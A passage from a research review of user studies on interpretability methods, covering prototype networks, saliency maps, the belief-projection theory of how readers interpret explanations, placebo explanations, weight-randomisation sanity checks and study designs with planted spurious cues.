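| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 95.2% | 43.0% |

ProtoTree has the lowest consistency of the five networks, but people accepted nearly nine in ten of its prototypes. Across the networks, consistency has a rank correlation of zero with acceptance and about 0.5 with the similarity of matches, though five networks are too few to conclude much from either correlation.

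The measures differ because the consistency score covers a prototype's matches across many test photographs, whereas participants who judged acceptability saw each prototype once, on the training image it came from. They would therefore accept a prototype that neatly marks a head in its training image, even if it matched wings and bellies in every other photograph.

The set-ups also differ in ways that could change the numbers. Davoodi and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is not one of Huang and colleagues' five backbones. They also combined results from birds, cars and other animals, whereas these consistency scores cover only birds. Their participants judged a contour around the active area, but the consistency score uses a fixed box around the peak. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap for ProtoTree comes from the question asked and how much from the networks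 and displays.

A closer human equivalent of consistency is to have people sort many matches of the same prototype into categories. Turbé and colleagues did this for ProtoFM on the bird photographs. For each of its 77 prototypes, they drew 50 random images in which the prototype contributed to the prediction, then calculated the share that fell into the most common category. The share averaged 86% and reached 100% for 17 prototypes. They don't state how many people sorted the images.

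Having people do the sorting also revealed meanings that bird-part labels can't capture but that a user would want to know about. One prototype mostly matched humans in the photographs, and another matched text such as signatures.

People's judgments can miss problems that automatic tests detect. Turbé and colleagues found that PIP-Net scored perfectly on consistency but 0 on target sensitivity when tested on FunnyBirds, a dataset of cartoon birds. Its prototypes would be easy to name, but they did not show what separated the classes. ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, scored 0 on consistency and 0.92 on target sensitivity.

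Kim and colleagues directly compared automatic scores with people's judgments, but only for GradCAM. Three measures of how well the heatmap lined up with the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction. This is only indirect evidence about prototypes, because their automatic scores measure other properties.

### How useful single prototypes are

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people whether prototypes helped to identify a class. The ten classes came from a dataset of everyday images, so participants needed no expert knowledge. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as totally useful.

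The result for ProtoTree is far below the 89.6% that Davoodi and colleagues' participants found acceptable. The studies differed in their images and backbones, and also in their questions. A patch of fur can be a clearly visible part of an animal but give little help in identifying the animal.

The same 15 people still guessed the class correctly from a set of ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, compared with 55% for ProtoTree's. One clear picture in a set is enough for a correct guess, even if the others are useless. ProtoPNet's prototypes for "snowmobile", for example, include some that show the whole vehicle. ProtoTree shares prototypes between classes, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues note that the prototypes on its path to "snowmobile" suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow.

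However, asking people to guess a class from its prototypes is a weak test of an explanation. People could probably also name the class from ten random crops of snowmobile photographs, even though those crops would have nothing to do with how a network classifies snowmobiles.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

In several recent studies, participants answer questions whose right answers come from the model. *DisParQ* (2026) recruited 120 people, 40 for each of three sets of prototypes. In its part-retrieval task, each participant studies a prototype and then chooses which of four lettered regions in a new image it matches. The model has found all four regions, and the right answer is the one where it locates the prototype. There are no class numbers to count, so participants have to use the pictures. But the task tests only whether they can predict where a prototype will match, which they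 could do perfectly even if the prototype had no influence on the model's decision.

Another approach is to plant a fault and ask people to find it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) trained a ProtoPNet on bird photographs with distracting patches added. The researchers identified 27 of its 1,509 prototypes as clearly focused on the added patches and expected users to remove these. The task resembles what a developer would do with prototypes, and researchers can score the answers. But they found the 27 by looking at the prototypes and their closest training patches, so the answer key doesn't include faults that can't be seen in the pictures.

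*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) has people correct the prototypes. Participants say whether a prototype is inconsistent. If it is, they sort its patches into two concepts, then judge whether the two new prototypes are more consistent than the original. Because they are judging their own sorting, a favourable answer may partly reflect satisfaction with their work. Ratings from people who had not done the sorting would be stronger evidence.

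Other studies still mainly measure whether an explanation looks convincing. *EPIC* (2025), which extracts prototypes from ordinary trained classifiers, reports two user studies. In one, participants were significantly confident in the model's correct predictions. HIVE's participants accepted most wrong predictions as well as most correct ones, so this result is informative only alongside the figure for wrong predictions. In EPIC's other study, participants judged which of the model's top two classes it had chosen, which is closer to HIVE's distinction task.

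*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to create the pictures that represent each concept. Participants chose between an explanation based on strongly activated classes and one based on random classes. They were right 73% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for another method, InfoDisent. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. If guessing succeeds half the time, the reported p-value would fit roughly 60 to 80 answers, or 20 to 27 people answering three ImageNet questions each.

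This task may be easy for reasons unrelated to how the classifier makes decisions. ProDG starts the image generator from class names, so its pictures for a tortoise may simply look like tortoises. A participant can then reject the random alternative because it shows other objects. Borycki and colleagues also report average preference ranks of 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. They describe the difference between ProDG and InfoDisent as significant, but not the larger difference between ProDG and EPIC. This can't be right, because their test applies the same threshold to every pair.

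Prototypes can also explain systems that act instead of classifying images. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with two groups of 25 people, who predicted how an agent would behave in familiar and unfamiliar situations in a car-racing game. One group saw prototypes, and the other was told that no explanation was available. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures without increasing their overall confidence, a better result than in HIVE, where people trusted wrong predictions. But the comparison group saw no images, so the benefit may have come from seeing any examples of the game. A third group shown randomly chosen scenes could have tested this.

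### Tests with doctors

Medical studies have the expert participants that HIVE lacked, but they can be very small. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations of masses, each based on the two most activated prototypes. She found the explanations satisfying in 50% of cases where the network predicted a benign mass and 89% where it predicted a malignant one. Her instructions were to give low scores to explanations that highlighted irrelevant regions or missed regions where a radiologist would look. Her ratings therefore measure agreement with medical practice, and an explanation that accurately showed the network relying on the wrong region would get a low score.

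Researchers can make a similar comparison without a user study by having doctors mark the relevant regions in advance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports an average overlap (IoU) of 0.25 between prototypes and boxes that doctors drew on mammograms and images of colorectal polyps. Two boxes of equal size with this IoU share 40% of each box's area. The overlap varied greatly from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

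Prinster and colleagues (2024) measured radiologists' diagnostic performance. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), the radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice when its explanations pointed to features of the image they were reading than when its explanations were based on prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so asking them which explanation they preferred might not have revealed it. The comparison doesn't show whether prototypes were better or worse for them than no explanation.

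## How readers' expectations shape what they see in an explanation

HIVE's participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, which Kim and colleagues attributed to confirmation bias. They couldn't test this because they hadn't recorded what participants expected before seeing an explanation. Other researchers have measured or manipulated people's expectations and found that these affect both what people think a model will do and what meaning they read into its parts.

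### Belief projection as a formula

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people start by expecting a model to decide as they would (belief projection). When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given. The idea of belief projection draws on psychology experiments in which people who knew little about someone else's preferences assumed those preferences were like their own.

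The theory deals with saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel influenced a prediction. Suppose a reader has to guess whether a classifier labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill". If the map marks the area that the reader would have picked out to justify "quill", the reader moves towards "quill". Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

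P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ [ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x) ]

Here x is the image, c is a class and e is the map. The prior, P(c | x), is how likely the reader thinks it is that the model chose class c before seeing any map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how likely the reader would be to give this map as an explanation for class c. The sum runs over all the classes on offer. The likelihood has an exponential form:

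p(e | c, x) = λ × exp[ −λ × (1 − similarity) ]

The similarity measures how closely the map on the screen matches the one the reader would draw for that class. It is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. Yang and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the maps pixel by pixel, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the maps' lengths as vectors. The decay rate λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

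In the table's example, the reader gives the true label a prior of 0.73, and the map looks more like the one the reader would draw for the alternative. The decay rate of 5 is illustrative because Yang and colleagues don't report the value they fitted.

| Class | Prior | Similarity | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Belief after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.73 | 0.4 | 5 × exp(−3) = 0.249 | 0.182 | 0.27 |
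| Alternative | 0.27 | 0.8 | 5 × exp(−1) = 1.839 | 0.497 | 0.73 |

The map reverses the reader's belief about which label the model will choose, but only if the decay rate exceeds about 2.5. With a rate of 1, belief in the true label would fall only to 0.64, and the reader would still expect the model to choose it.

With two classes, only the difference between the similarities matters. If both were 0.1, instead of 0.4 and 0.8, belief in the true label would stay at 0.73, just as it would if both were 0.9. A reader who followed the formula would therefore learn nothing from a map that looked equally strange for both classes. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that such a map might make a real reader start to distrust the model.

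The formula also doesn't account for how faithful the map is. The likelihood depends only on the map shown and the map the reader has in mind, so an invented map would change the reader's belief as much as an accurate one that looked the same.

### The test with saliency maps

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two labels for each photograph and guessed which one the model had assigned. One was the true label, and the other was the model's wrong label or, if the model was right, a class it easily confused with the true one. Of the participants, 41 guessed without an explanation and 46 guessed with a saliency map.

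To estimate what readers would expect, Yang and colleagues had other people outline the important regions of each photograph. The final sample had 65 people for the true label and 72 for the alternative. They used the average outline as the reader's own map, and the average guess of the 41 people without maps as the prior.

Without maps, 73% of people's guesses were the true label, although the model had chosen it for only 34% of the photographs. The study's regression results give the share of guesses that matched the model's answer:

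| Photographs | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (59) | 33% | 47% |
| Model right (30) | 86% | 83% |

The maps helped people predict the model's errors, where readers who project their own beliefs onto the model should need the most help. But even with the maps, people predicted these errors correctly only 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The average improvement was 8 percentage points, and the maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

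The 73% is consistent with belief projection but doesn't establish it. Yang and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would label the photographs themselves, and someone who believes that image classifiers are accurate would also choose the true label. Separating the two explanations would require photographs that people tend to mislabel, because projection would then lead them to predict the wrong label.

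The formula's predictions for the 89 photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' performance. The data supported all six hypotheses that Yang and colleagues had registered in advance, but this correlation was not among them. It may also overstate how well the formula works. Some photographs are much easier to guess than others with or without a map, so the prior alone would probably have produced a substantial correlation.

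In a comparison that the researchers did register, using the full formula, which includes the maps, instead of the prior alone reduced the average squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). Replacing the similarity measure with a plain pixel-by-pixel difference raised the error by only 0.005, which preserved about two thirds of the improvement. The evidence that people compare the map with their own expectations is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they make the comparison.

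The results also describe an average reader. Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of the 160 people who outlined regions for the true label because their outlines differed too much from the group's. They meant to exclude people who weren't paying attention, but the rule would also exclude an attentive person with unusual expectations. A specialist might expect different regions to matter and so read the same map differently.

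### How far the theory applies to prototypes

Yang and colleagues tested only saliency maps, so applying their theory to prototypes is an inference. The theory most plausibly applies to the box on the new photograph, which is a crude saliency map. A reader who would identify a woodpecker by its head can compare the box with that region, and will probably find a box on the head convincing and a box on a branch suspicious.

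The inference is weaker for the training patch next to it. To compare that patch with their own explanation, readers would have to imagine which of thousands of training patches they would have chosen. The display also encourages a simpler comparison between the patch and the region it matched. HIVE's participants seem to have done this, since they tended to choose the species whose prototypes they rated most similar to the photograph. They could make this comparison without any expectation about how the network works.

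People also need some knowledge of a subject to have expectations about it. Most of HIVE's participants probably couldn't have told the bird species apart, so in the four-option task they would have started with about equal belief in each option, and equal priors cancel out of Bayes' rule. Many of the explanations for wrong predictions may have been convincing simply because they showed birds that looked alike. A radiologist knows where to look on a mammogram before seeing any explanation, so belief projection should have a larger effect in mammography.

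The theory also suggests why a well-placed box can hide a network's bad reason for its answer. In the JPEG experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, a display of two matching heads would have hidden the network's reliance on compression artefacts. Suppose this display has a similarity of 0.8 to what a reader expects for the true species and 0.4 to what they expect for the alternative. With the same prior and decay rate as before, the reader's belief in the true label rises from 0.73 to 0.95. The reader may predict the network's answer correctly but be wrong about the reason, with nothing in the display to reveal the mistake.

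### Naming a component from its strongest examples

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how naming a neuron from the examples that activate it most can go wrong in BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. Someone who saw only these questions would have named it a song neuron.

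The same neuron in the same model responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in two datasets. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the pattern in each dataset looks like the neuron's meaning until someone tries another dataset.

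To find out how common this is, they used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three sentences in a set shared. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (which mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

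| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets. They found patterns as often in random directions as in neurons, so finding a pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. In an image network, however, Bau and colleagues found that individual units matched far more concepts than random mixtures did. The results may differ partly because Bau and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts, while the annotators could name anything they noticed.

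Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to BERT and the datasets. BERT places sentences about similar things close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences from a different dataset come from a different cluster. The patterns were therefore mostly real properties of the sentences. Readers who expect a neuron to have one simple meaning mistakenly conclude that it detects whatever its top ten sentences share.

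The annotators also saw some patterns that may not have been there. They reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction, and agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets. An annotator working alone would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets on average. This false-alarm rate is too low to explain the 80% rate for neurons, but high enough to matter when one researcher names hundreds of components.

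Some directions do keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset but only 1.9% in all four, so most of these patterns didn't carry over from one kind of text to another. The annotation study was small and covered only BERT's last layer, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

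*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that predict one specific next word or word piece, which are more likely to behave the same way in every context. It also uses a varied collection of texts, and each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of it. The paper says the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations for later work. Zimmermann and colleagues' results for image networks suggest that such activations matter.

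The same risk applies to descriptions that a language model writes from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and probably to a lesser extent to prototypes. A ProtoPNet for birds compares its prototypes with bird photographs, so a label based on such photographs only has to hold for that kind of image. If someone uses the network on pictures from a different source, the closest matches could have something else in common, and the old label might no longer fit.

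People also invent reasons when they can't find a pattern. In the interviews for *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw the words that a classifier used to identify fake reviews. When they couldn't make sense of a highlighted word, they either ignored it or made up an explanation that the model's behavior didn't support. When given a proposed reason for the prediction, they checked it carefully but tended to accept it if it fitted their own rules for spotting fakes.

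### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand a machine's behaviour much as they understand a person's. They look for what in the world affected the machine, how the machine represented it internally, and what would have had to be different for the machine to act otherwise (the contrast case). If an explanation omits one of these, readers invent it, often by imagining how they would have represented the situation themselves.

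In one of their examples, which is close to a prototype explanation, a classifier decides whether animals are carnivores. It labels a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is a training image of a tiger that influenced the decision. A reader may conclude that the classifier recognises the cat family, or perhaps that it treats stripes as a sign of a carnivore. The classifier then wrongly labels a lion as a non-carnivore, and the explanation is the same tiger. The reader may now take the tiger as a contrast and ask what it has that the lion lacks. The reader interprets the same image differently because the classifier's answer is different.

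In another example, an analysis of a cat photograph finds that the network's internal representation includes the concept "whiskers". Readers will naturally assume the cat's whiskers caused this, though the cause could be long blades of grass in the background. If so, the network would behave the same way on photographs with grass and no whiskers.

A ProtoPNet display gives readers more information than the tiger example does, because it marks the matching regions in both images. Readers still have to decide for themselves which property the match is based on. If they call a prototype that matches red crowns a "crown detector", they assume the network uses the human concept of a crown, although it may have responded to the colour alone.

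Jacovi and colleagues analyse explanation methods but don't test their argument on readers. They cite experiments that support it, including a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both AI students and people without AI training attributed human-like thinking to a system. Participants did this more when the explanations were in ordinary sentences. These findings support the general tendency to see human-like thinking in a system, but they don't show how often that tendency leads people to misread a prototype.

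Under one standard, an explanation succeeds if it gives readers a mental model that further observations don't contradict, even if the explanation isn't fully faithful. This standard is practical because people can test their mental model by looking at more cases. But suppose a classifier responds to long grass and a reader thinks it responds to whiskers. If every photograph with long grass also contained a cat with whiskers, the reader would never see a contradiction but would still be wrong. That mistake could be acceptable to someone who only needs to predict the classifier's answers on similar photographs, but not to someone who needs to know the reason for a decision.

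### First impressions

People are often more influenced by what they see first, which psychologists call anchoring, although under Bayes' rule the order of evidence does not affect the final belief. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this happens with an AI system and whether explanations prevent it.

Students had to decide whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, using a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for activities such as cutting a carrot. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Everyone checked the same rules, but some people started with the ones the tool handled well and others with the ones it handled badly. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer and what the tool had detected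 in them. The analysis covered 110 people.

Participants who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Those who saw its strengths first judged these abilities more accurately but made more mistakes, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to their relying too much on the tool. The order explained only about 6% of the variation in each result. Explanations had no significant effect on mistakes about the rules and didn't remove the effect of the order.

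Participants then predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, and those who had not were right 60.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People with explanations were still more confident, and the difference was clear among those who had seen the tool's weaknesses first. Seeing errors early left that group less sure of their predictions if they had no explanations, while those who had explanations were more confident but no more accurate.

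*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap with a newer kind of explanation. In the experiment, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Practice may account for some of the extra confidence, because the explanations came second.

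First impressions can also affect how people read later explanations. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants interpreted one explanation and then received a dashboard with three, which together contained the information they needed. Most took apparent agreement as confirmation of their first interpretation and tended to ignore explanations that conflicted with it, rather than treating the three as answers to different questions. One participant decided that an earlier reading of a chart must be right because another explanation seemed to agree, although the two explanations supported different kinds of conclusion.

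This behaviour does not fit Yang and colleagues' formula, in which a mismatch shifts belief as readily as a match does. The difference may arise because their participants made a quick choice about each photograph, whereas those in the dashboard study had already committed to an interpretation. The formula may therefore describe a first look at an explanation better than a longer investigation. Adding an activation map or a list of class scores to a prototype display may not correct a reader who has already decided what the prototype means.

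### How expectations help readers

Expectations also make it possible to learn from an explanation. In Yang and colleagues' formula, a reader with no idea which regions matter for either class would find the map equally similar to what they expected for each, and so would learn nothing from it. People predicted the model's errors better with maps because some maps looked wrong for the true label. A doctor who sees a skin-lesion classifier highlight a coloured patch beside the lesion notices the problem only because they expected it to highlight the lesion.

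The interviews about fake reviews also support this. Proposed reasons helped participants see where their reasoning agreed or disagreed with the model's. One participant said an explanation increased their confidence only when the reasoning made sense. This is sensible if the explanation is faithful. If it isn't, the reader may reject a sound prediction because of a bad explanation, or accept a bad prediction because the explanation looks right.

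Readers have reason to investigate a surprising explanation but not a familiar one, so they are more likely to notice when a network relies on the wrong region than when it uses the wrong property of the right region. Several networks are designed to keep their prototypes on the object, which removes many of the surprises a reader could notice.

Better expectations can also help people correct a system. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use a music recommender for five days and adjust it to their taste. Everyone learned how to use the controls, and about half were also taught for 15 minutes how the recommender worked, such as how it decided that two artists were similar. The researchers used six multiple-choice questions, weighted by confidence, to measure how sound each person's mental model was on a scale from −24 to 24.

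The people who had the extra teaching had sounder mental models on both the first and fifth days. Using the recommender didn't significantly improve either group's average score. But the group without the extra teaching became more confident that they understood the recommender, rising from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, even though they had plenty of chances to notice that their expectations were wrong. In a later paper, Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted whether office workers were available. Its users often tried to fit contradictory evidence into what they already believed about it.

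The soundness of people's final mental models didn't predict their satisfaction with the recommendations. People whose models improved most during the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation. In the group with extra teaching, those who improved more also made more adjustments (correlation 0.39). Kulesza and colleagues conclude that improving a fairly sound mental model helps people correct a system. However, these are correlations, and the main outcomes are people's own opinions, since only the listener can say whether a playlist suits them.

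The later paper, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), examined what an explanation needs to contain. Its 17 participants received explanations of another music recommender that varied in soundness (how truthfully they described it) and completeness (how much of it they described). Three of the four participants with the best mental models had received explanations high in both. Completeness seemed to matter more, but people lost trust in very unsound explanations. With only 17 people in four groups, the results suggest only tentatively that showing a few prototypes without their weights or the competing classes may leave too much for readers to fill in.

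The group's study of a text classifier, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, reports larger benefits. The 77 participants taught the classifier to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. Explanations increased participants' understanding by 52% and let them correct the classifier's mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Those with explanations could also change which words the classifier used, while the others could only label messages, so better understanding may not account for all of the gain. In an additional analysis that let the classifier use every word, participants without explanations had the more accurate classifiers, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages.

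## Designing a study that separates the model from the reader

Suppose a researcher tests whether ProtoPNet's explanations help people understand a bird classifier. Participants who predict its answers well may have learned how it works, or they may have just named the right species, which is usually the classifier's answer too. If participants trust the classifier more after seeing the explanations, any explanation might have had the same effect. The researcher can tell these possibilities apart by giving different groups different explanations and by testing participants on photographs where the classifier doesn't do what they would expect.

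### The four groups

The study uses two similar species, which participants know only as A and B. Everyone sees the same photographs, classifier answers and three reference photographs of each species. The reference photographs are included because HIVE's heatmaps helped people much more once they could see what the predicted species looked like. Each participant sees one of four displays, assigned at random.

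| Group | What appears beside the classifier's answer |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Real explanation | The prototypes that contributed most, each with the region it matched |
| Placebo | Prototypes and box positions from another test photograph, chosen at random from either species |
| Randomised weights | Prototypes and matches from a copy of the network with random weights |

The placebo has to come from one of the two species, chosen at random. ProtoPNet has only ten prototypes per species, so a placebo from another photograph with the same answer would show nearly the same prototypes as the real explanation.

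For the last group, the researcher gives a copy of the network random weights and reruns the projection step, so that each prototype is again a patch of a training photograph. The display shows the trained network's answer with the random copy's prototypes for that species. The patches still come from photographs of that species, but training had no influence on which patches appear or what they match.

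| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Real and none | The total effect of the explanation, whatever its cause |
| Placebo and none | The effect of seeing something that looks like an explanation |
| Real and placebo | The effect of prototypes that belong to this photograph and answer |
| Randomised and placebo | The effect of seeing patches of the predicted species, chosen without any training |
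| Real and randomised | The effect of what the network learned |

Many studies make only the comparison in the top row. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends including a group without explanations and a group with other explanations, such as random ones, when a study compares methods.

### Evidence from placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

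*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals in three groups of 10, which received no explanations, placebo explanations or real ones. A typical placebo was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Median agreement with a statement about trusting the algorithm was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations. Eight people in the placebo group felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who had real explanations and two who had none.

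The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a difference of four to zero could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 on an exact test). The placebo was also not quite empty, because people who received it were told that following the recommendation would give the best result. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

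A larger experiment found that people can be equally satisfied after placebo and real explanations but learn different amounts. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people tried to choose the best ages at which to claim US retirement benefits. They practised on ten cases with real explanations, placebos or none, and then solved ten more without help. Their average errors on the second ten were 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after none. The groups given real and placebo explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

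These results also show why a placebo group can't replace a group with no explanation. Real explanations led to significantly smaller errors than placebos did (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller errors than no explanation did (p = 0.07). Real explanations did beat both on bonus payments, which rewarded answers close to the best age. The placebo group's errors were no smaller than those of people who saw no explanation, so part of the gap between real and placebo explanations may come from placebos distracting people.

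Placebo explanations don't always make people's judgements more favourable. In the retirement study, people with placebos were no more satisfied with the practice than people without explanations, although an earlier chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), argues that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A prototype placebo could also lead people to underestimate accuracy if its boxes often land on empty sky. A pilot test can check whether participants notice that something is wrong with the display.

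### Evidence from randomised models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. GradCAM's heatmaps changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were random.

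"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy on the training images, which is possible only by memorising them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a reader could have found the map reasonable. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

People can miss large changes in a map, most clearly with a method called Integrated Gradients. When only the top layers had been randomised, the rank correlation between the old and new maps had already dropped to about zero, taking into account whether each pixel was evidence for or against the class. But the outline of the bird was still visible after many more layers had been randomised. This is why the study shows such displays to people as well as comparing them by computer.

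Later work has made failures on this test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In an image with a single object, a good map and a meaningless one may highlight the same place. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) likewise argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the weights, which the test checks, a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

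Nauta and colleagues describe a test for explanations built into a model, in which the researcher randomises the explanation and checks that the output changes. ProtoPNet should pass easily, because it calculates its class scores from the prototypes. Passing wouldn't show whether people can tell from the patches what the network matched.

For the bird study, the researcher should compare the real and randomised displays before recruiting anyone. If the two displays highlight nearly the same regions, people are unlikely to learn more from one than from the other. A difference is easier to find when the photographs contain something besides the bird that the network may or may not use.

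### Choosing test cases that go against expectations

If a species classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who always names the true species will predict 90% of its answers without understanding it. Yang and colleagues' theory of belief projection suggests that many people will do roughly this. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) therefore balanced the model's right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal had done.

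A planted cue gives the researcher more control, because it creates errors with a known cause. Here, the researcher adds a small tag to the training photographs of species A, so that the network learns to answer A when it sees the tag. Whether the network really did learn this has to be measured. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for the purpose:

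spurious score = share of images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added

The calculation uses only images that lack the cue and that the model had assigned to another class. If adding the tag changes the model's answer from B to A on 180 of 200 such images, the score is 0.90. A model counted as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* used a less direct method, choosing the network with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy as the one most likely to have learned the planted patches.

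The table shows a possible test set of 24 photographs and how two kinds of participant would do at predicting the network's answers.

| Photographs | Network's answer | Correct guesses by someone who names the true species | Correct guesses by someone who also knows that the tag means A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 without a tag | Right | 6 | 6 |
| 6 without a tag | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of A with a tag | A, right | 6 | 6 |
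| 6 of B with a tag | A, wrong | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **18** |

Only photographs of B with a tag distinguish the two participants. The examples people study beforehand must also include some photographs of this kind, or nobody could learn the rule from the examples.

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests that finding such a cue without a hint is difficult. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants knew that it might rely on an irrelevant cue. These are the median ratings:

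| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Model with cue, no warning | Model with cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
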